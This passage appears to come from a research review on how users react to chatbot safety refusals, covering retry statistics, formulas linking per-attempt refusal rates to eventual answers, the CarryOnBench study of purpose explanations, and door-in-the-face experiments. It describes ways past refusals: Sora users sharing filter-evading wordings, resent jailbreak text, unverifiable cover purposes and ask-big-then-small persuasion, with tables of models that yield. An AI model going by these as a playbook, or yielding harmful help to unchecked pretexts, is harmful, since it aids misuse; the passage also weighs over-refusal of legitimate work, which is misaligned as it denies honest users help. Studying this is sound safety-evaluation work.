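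Whether people try again may depend on how obvious the failure is. O'Brien and colleagues found that people asked the chatbot to use a web page in more than one conversation at 18% of the addresses with such requests, but no one asked for images in more than one conversation at any of the 62 addresses with image requests. A missing picture is easy to notice, whereas the chatbot sometimes pretended to have read a page. The same might be true of safety refusals, since a partial or evasive answer is less obviously a refusal than a flat no. However, people who want forbidden help may behave differently from programmers who have misunderstood a tool.

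Evidence about arguing is mostly anecdotal, apart from the 8.1% who complained without retrying. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) quotes users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, who objected to blocked prompts and to rules that seemed to change from day to day. Some worked out that the filter reacted to keywords, and they shared ways of wording prompts to avoid it. Their comments don't show how many people use these methods.

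None of these studies counts how often people respond to a safety refusal by explaining their purpose or asking for less. These may be the most natural reactions for someone with a harmless request, but they are easy to miss because an explanation can look like a retry and a smaller request can look like a new topic.

### Older models and unusual users

The LMSYS conversations date from 2023, and the conversations with most of the GPT models in Kireyev's 13 pools date from 2023 and 2024. The newest model, GPT-4.1-mini, is the least informative because its 20,690 conversations, from April to July 2025, came from only 1,017 addresses, and hardly anyone sent a second message whatever the model did. Every WildChat conversation with o1-mini, another later model, ended after the first answer, so Kireyev could not use it. These patterns look more like automated use or a quirk of the site than people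 reacting to a chatbot. Current models may also refuse in different ways, for example by offering a safer alternative, and people may respond to that differently.

Kireyev warns against applying his figures to consumer products. The enthusiasts and testers on both sites may retry out of curiosity when an ordinary customer would give up. WildChat had no accounts, so its users could keep asking for forbidden help without risking a suspension. On the LMSYS site, a visitor who got a refusal could switch to one of two dozen other models, and might end a conversation just to do that.

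Studies of resending also depend on knowing which messages came from the same person. WildChat's network addresses identify people only roughly, so Deshmukh and colleagues merged addresses whose story prompts were nearly identical. This left 2,583 inferred users. The median user had one edit tree, but one user had 5,560.

Merging IP addresses groups the messages of someone who switches networks, but it can also combine strangers who copied the same prompt from a forum. If a model refused one of them and another sent the same text an hour later, the study would wrongly count a resend. Counting only resends within two hours makes this less likely, and comparing each user with themselves prevents the heaviest users from dominating the result. A company whose users sign in could follow each account across conversations and avoid most of these errors.

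## What repeated attempts do to a refusal rate

A benchmark usually asks a model each question once, but a user can keep asking until the model answers. If someone sends a request four times and gets three refusals and then an answer, the model has refused 75% of the attempts, but the person still got an answer. The refusal rate per attempt can therefore differ greatly from the share of people who never get the help they asked for.

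Suppose that a refused user tries again with probability a, and that each new attempt succeeds with probability s. Let E be the share of refused requests that the model eventually answers. A retry either succeeds or leaves the user where they were before it, so

E = a · [s + (1 − s) · E]

which gives

E = as / (1 − a(1 − s))

The resends of story prompts in the previous section give rough values of 17% for a and 36% for s, so E is 0.0612 / 0.8912, or about 6.9%. If the model refuses 98% of first attempts, resending raises the share of people who get an answer from 2% to almost 9%.

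This is only an illustration, since it covers resends alone, uses averages from story writing and assumes that the chances never change. The 17% from Deshmukh and colleagues is also probably too high for all refused users, because it leaves out those who sent nothing more. Counting people who reword or explain the request would raise a.

Combining 98% with 36% is more doubtful, because a model that refuses 98% of first attempts probably refuses most retries too. The table shows what share of people never get an answer from such a model, for different values of a and s.

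| Chance that a refused user tries again | Each retry succeeds 2% of the time | 7% | 36% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 97.6% | 96.6% | 91.3% |
| 50% | 96.1% | 91.6% | 72.1% |
| 90% | 83.1% | 60.1% | 23.1% |

If retries succeed no more often than first attempts, resends by casual users hardly matter. But for users determined to get forbidden help, a approaches 1, so E does too for any s above zero. A benchmark refusal rate is therefore least informative about these users.

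### Different models with the same refusal rate

Repeating a request helps a user get an answer only if the model's response can change. Suppose model A always answers 2% of harmful requests and always refuses the rest, while model B answers every harmful request 2% of the time. A benchmark that sends each request once would measure a refusal rate of about 98% for both. If every user sent the same request ten times, 98% of model A's users would still get no answer, compared with about 82% of model B's.

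*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often models change their answers to the same prompt. Larsen gave four small open models 876 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of prompts.

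The share of prompts that would get full help on a retry is probably smaller than the share that changed label, because a change from a refusal to partial help also counts and some changes came from the judge. Even with the temperature at zero, which should remove the randomness, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label.

The chance of success also depends on the topic. With Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the prompts about copyrighted material were unstable, meaning that fewer than 80% of the answers to a prompt had the same label. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm were unstable. Resending a prompt might therefore get someone the full text of a novel but not instructions for self-harm, so a single value of s doesn't show how much the chance varies between topics.

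For the same model, a single answer matched the overall result from all 20 answers in 92.5% of cases. Many of the mismatches should cancel out over hundreds of prompts, so asking once can still give a good estimate of the refusal rate per attempt. But asking once can't show how many of the refused prompts the model would answer on a second try.

Small changes in wording can alter the probability of a harmful answer even when the meaning stays the same, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found by comparing harmful queries with rewrites by the model Grok-3. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from others, though estimates for several wordings predicted the risk on new queries well. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses similar probabilities to forecast how risk grows when a model receives far more queries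 than a developer can test. Its forecasts assume that later queries resemble the tested ones, which may not be true if users learn from each refusal what to change.

### Repeated attempts in a log

Persistent users can also raise the refusal rate in a chat log without the model refusing anyone new. Each refused first attempt leads on average to

T = a / (1 − a(1 − s))

retries. If r is the refusal rate on first attempts, the rate over all attempts is

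refusal rate in the log = r · [1 + (1 − s)T] / (1 + rT)

Suppose 1,000 people each make one request and the model refuses 100 of them. If 90% of users try again after each refusal and 36% of retries succeed, they make about 212 more attempts, of which the model refuses 136. The log contains 236 refusals in 1,212 attempts, a refusal rate of 19.5%, although only 10% of people were ever refused and 2.4% never got an answer.

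Retries raise the rate only if the model refuses them more often than first attempts. In this example it refuses 64% of retries. If it had refused 98% of first attempts, the same behaviour would have lowered the rate in the log to about 75%.

Repeated messages are common in some real logs. Kireyev matched 739 pairs of similar first messages to compare refused and answered conversations in the GPT-3.5 pool. In 455 of the pairs, the wording was almost identical. In one pair, the same user sent a well-known jailbreak text twice, and the model refused it once and answered it once.

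The refusal rate for one version of GPT-4 Turbo rose from 8.4% in November 2023 to 25.4% in March 2024. The model and its settings stayed the same, so the cause was probably a change in what people sent. Kireyev doesn't report how much of the rise came from repeats. Researchers could find out by grouping each user's near-identical messages and counting each group once.

### Explaining a harmless purpose

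Users can also explain why they are asking. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng and colleagues used CarryOnBench, a benchmark released in April 2026, to test how 14 models respond to such explanations. It pairs 398 harmful-sounding queries from SORRY-Bench with harmless purposes. For example, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, then explains that they are taking a marketing course. The researchers planned 5,970 conversations with different sequences of follow-ups and had Gemini 3 Flash write the user's messages.

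Each query had a checklist of information that would serve the harmless purpose, with 18 items on average. A conversation's score is the share of items that appear in at least one reply. First replies covered 10.5% to 37.6% of the checklist, depending on the model. When the user stated the purpose at once, a single reply covered 25.1% to 72.1%. When the user clarified the purpose later, the whole conversation covered 37.0% to 75.2%. The first replies had therefore left out information that the models could provide.

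The table shows five of the models. Its last two columns give the share of conversations with a harmful reply, as judged by GPT-5.2.

| Model | Checklist: first reply | Purpose stated at once | Purpose clarified later | Never clarified | Harmful: first reply | Harmful: any reply, purpose clarified later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 46% | 50% | 29% | 8% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 63% | 65% | 43% | 4% | 22% |
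| GPT-OSS-120B | 11% | 25% | 53% | 15% | 6% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 52% | 57% | 31% | 18% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 31% | 71% | 75% | 50% | 9% | 65% |

Thirteen of the 14 models covered more of the checklist in clarified conversations than when the user stated the purpose at once. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that context built up over a conversation works better than an early explanation. But the clarified conversations gave models several replies in which to cover the checklist, while the early explanation gave them one. Averaged across all 14 models, each reply from the second onward in the clarified conversations covered about 32% of the checklist, while a single reply to a query with its purpose covered about 53%. Some of the later replies answered messages such as "I see, okay", which lowers their average. Still, giving the reason at the start is probably better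 for a user who wants a good answer quickly.

The user's next message makes a large difference. Replies scored 16.4 points above the model's average reply when the user explained the purpose, and 14.9 points above it when the user made a new request that included the purpose. After pushback or plain rewording, which the researchers group together, replies scored 7.1 points below average. Arguing or rewording still helped somewhat. In conversations without any clarification, the total share of the checklist covered rose by 4.6 to 19.9 points after the first reply.

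These results show how models respond when users persist, but not how often users do. The simulated users always continued, whereas only about 14% of the refused conversations in Kireyev's logs went beyond the refusal. Most human raters found 82% of the simulated messages natural, but the raters agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance would predict.

### The safety cost

The share of conversations with a harmful reply rose for every model after clarification, by 4.3 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 55.6 for Qwen3-Next-80B. Some increase was likely because a conversation counts as harmful if any reply does, and the conversations averaged four replies. If each reply had the same independent chance of being harmful as the first, the share would be about 28% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 32% for Qwen3-Next-80B. The actual shares were 12% and 65%, so the follow-ups probably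 made Qwen3-Next-80B's later replies more likely to be harmful.

A test that scores only first replies can rank models wrongly. OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model, gave a harmful first reply in 4.5% of conversations, compared with 7.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. By the end of the conversations, OLMo had given a harmful reply in 37.6% of them, three times Claude's rate.

Cautious first replies, including refusals, also did not make the rest of the conversation safer. Zheng and colleagues grouped conversations by how much of the checklist the first reply covered, from none to more than half of what the model supplied when it knew the purpose. By the end of the clarified conversations, the most harmful reply averaged between 3.0 and 3.3 in every group, on a scale where 4 or more counts as harmful.

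First replies may still contain information about safety, because the groups reflect how useful the first reply was, not how harmful. In a separate analysis, each extra point of harmfulness in the first reply was associated with 0.56 more points of harmfulness for the whole conversation, although part of that link is automatic because the first reply counts towards the total.

How users clarify also affects how harmful the next reply is. Explaining the purpose without repeating the request raised harmfulness by 0.32 points relative to the model's average. Repeating the request with the purpose included raised it by 0.84 points and brought slightly less benefit. Perhaps models respond to an explanation alone with advice for the stated purpose, but return to the original request when the user repeats it.

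### Purposes that a model cannot check

A chatbot can't check whether someone is really taking a marketing course. A scammer can type the same sentence as a student, so a model that helps the student after an explanation may also help the scammer. Whether the explanation is useful evidence depends on who offers it. Let h be the share of people making a request who intend harm, t the share of honest users who give a certain explanation, and d the share of dishonest users who give it. Among those who give the explanation,

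share who intend harm = hd / [hd + (1 − h)t]

Suppose that 5% of users intend harm and 60% of the others explain why they are asking. If 30% of the users who intend harm offer the same explanation, only 2.6% of the people who give it intend harm, so the explanation is mildly reassuring. If 60% of them offer it, the share stays at 5% and the explanation is worthless as evidence. If all of them do, the share rises to 8.1%. A rule of helping anyone who gives a good reason would probably become less safe as people learned about it, because more of the users who intend harm would give one.

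Zheng and colleagues recognise that a harmless explanation could hide a bad purpose. They used purposes that human annotators had judged safe, so the simulated users were always honest, but the models did not have this information. CarryOnBench has no matching conversations in which the user lies, so it can measure how much honest users gain from a model's flexibility but not how much dishonest users would.

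A model can reduce the problem by giving information that serves the stated purpose but would be of little use to someone who had lied about it. This kind of answer can score well on the checklists because the researchers removed items that could help with misuse. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to this pattern. After clarification, its checklist coverage rose by 30 points, while its share of harmful conversations rose by only about four.

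### How people rate different refusals

An earlier experiment suggests that users also prefer limited help to a flat refusal. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people rate chatbot responses while imagining that they had either a harmless or a harmful purpose. The 3,840 ratings covered full answers and four kinds of refusal:

- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
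- an offer of related information
- partial compliance, which gives general information on the topic without usable details and never openly refuses

People liked full answers best. Compared with those, partial compliance lowered positive ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The imagined purpose had very little influence on the ratings overall. People preferred full answers even when playing someone with harmful aims, so high ratings are not evidence that a model was right to help.

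The nine models in the study seldom used partial compliance. This may be partly because reward models, which score answers during training, often ranked it last among the refusals. A deliberately vague answer can also leave people unaware that the model has withheld something, a drawback that the ratings may not capture. Partial compliance could also affect measured refusal rates, since a judge that looks for phrases such as "I can't" would count it as an answer, while one that looks for substantial help might count it as a refusal.

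The participants read one prepared response at a time and could not reply, so the study does not show whether partial compliance leads to fewer retries. They were also role-playing, and people may react differently when they actually want something. A study that Kireyev cites used real choices, about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, compared with 36% for other responses.

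### Whether a refusal changes the next answer

A refusal that stays in the conversation can affect what the model does next, but the retry formula treats every attempt alike. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* tested for this effect in nine commercial models in August 2026. The name comes from a sales technique in which someone makes a large request that they expect to be refused, then asks for what they really want.

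The experiment used 60 small requests, each asking the model to name one real institution of a certain type that deserved a particular criticism. The large version asked the model to rank every such institution, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. Each model got each small request ten times on its own, ten times after the large version, and ten times after a harmless factual question on the same topic.

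| Model | Complied when asked directly | After a harmless question | After the large request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

Four Claude models complied more often after refusing the large request. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied less often, by 15.5 to 23.0 points. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash showed no clear change. Every model complied less often even after the harmless question, so a refusal rate measured on single messages may not hold for the same requests later in a conversation.

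A further test separated the effect of asking for less from the effect of any earlier refusal. When the model had refused a large request on an unrelated topic, compliance with the small request rose by 16.8 points for Opus 5 but fell significantly for five other models. All nine models complied more often after refusing the related large request than after refusing the unrelated one, though for some the difference was tiny. Asking for less therefore seems to increase compliance, but with some models the earlier refusal reduces it by more.

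The gains did not extend to requests that models had refused on public benchmarks, where none of the six models tested improved significantly. Opus 5 complied 13.3 percentage points less often after refusing a larger version of the request. This fits Deshmukh and colleagues' finding that resending a request in the same conversation was less successful.

The kind of help requested may explain the difference. Most of the benchmark requests were for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send, whereas the 60 constructed requests were only for an opinion. When the study rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material as requests for an explanation of the same topic, the models answered 263 of them on all four attempts. Counting such an explanation as a successful retry would overstate harmful compliance, because the user did not get the help they first wanted.
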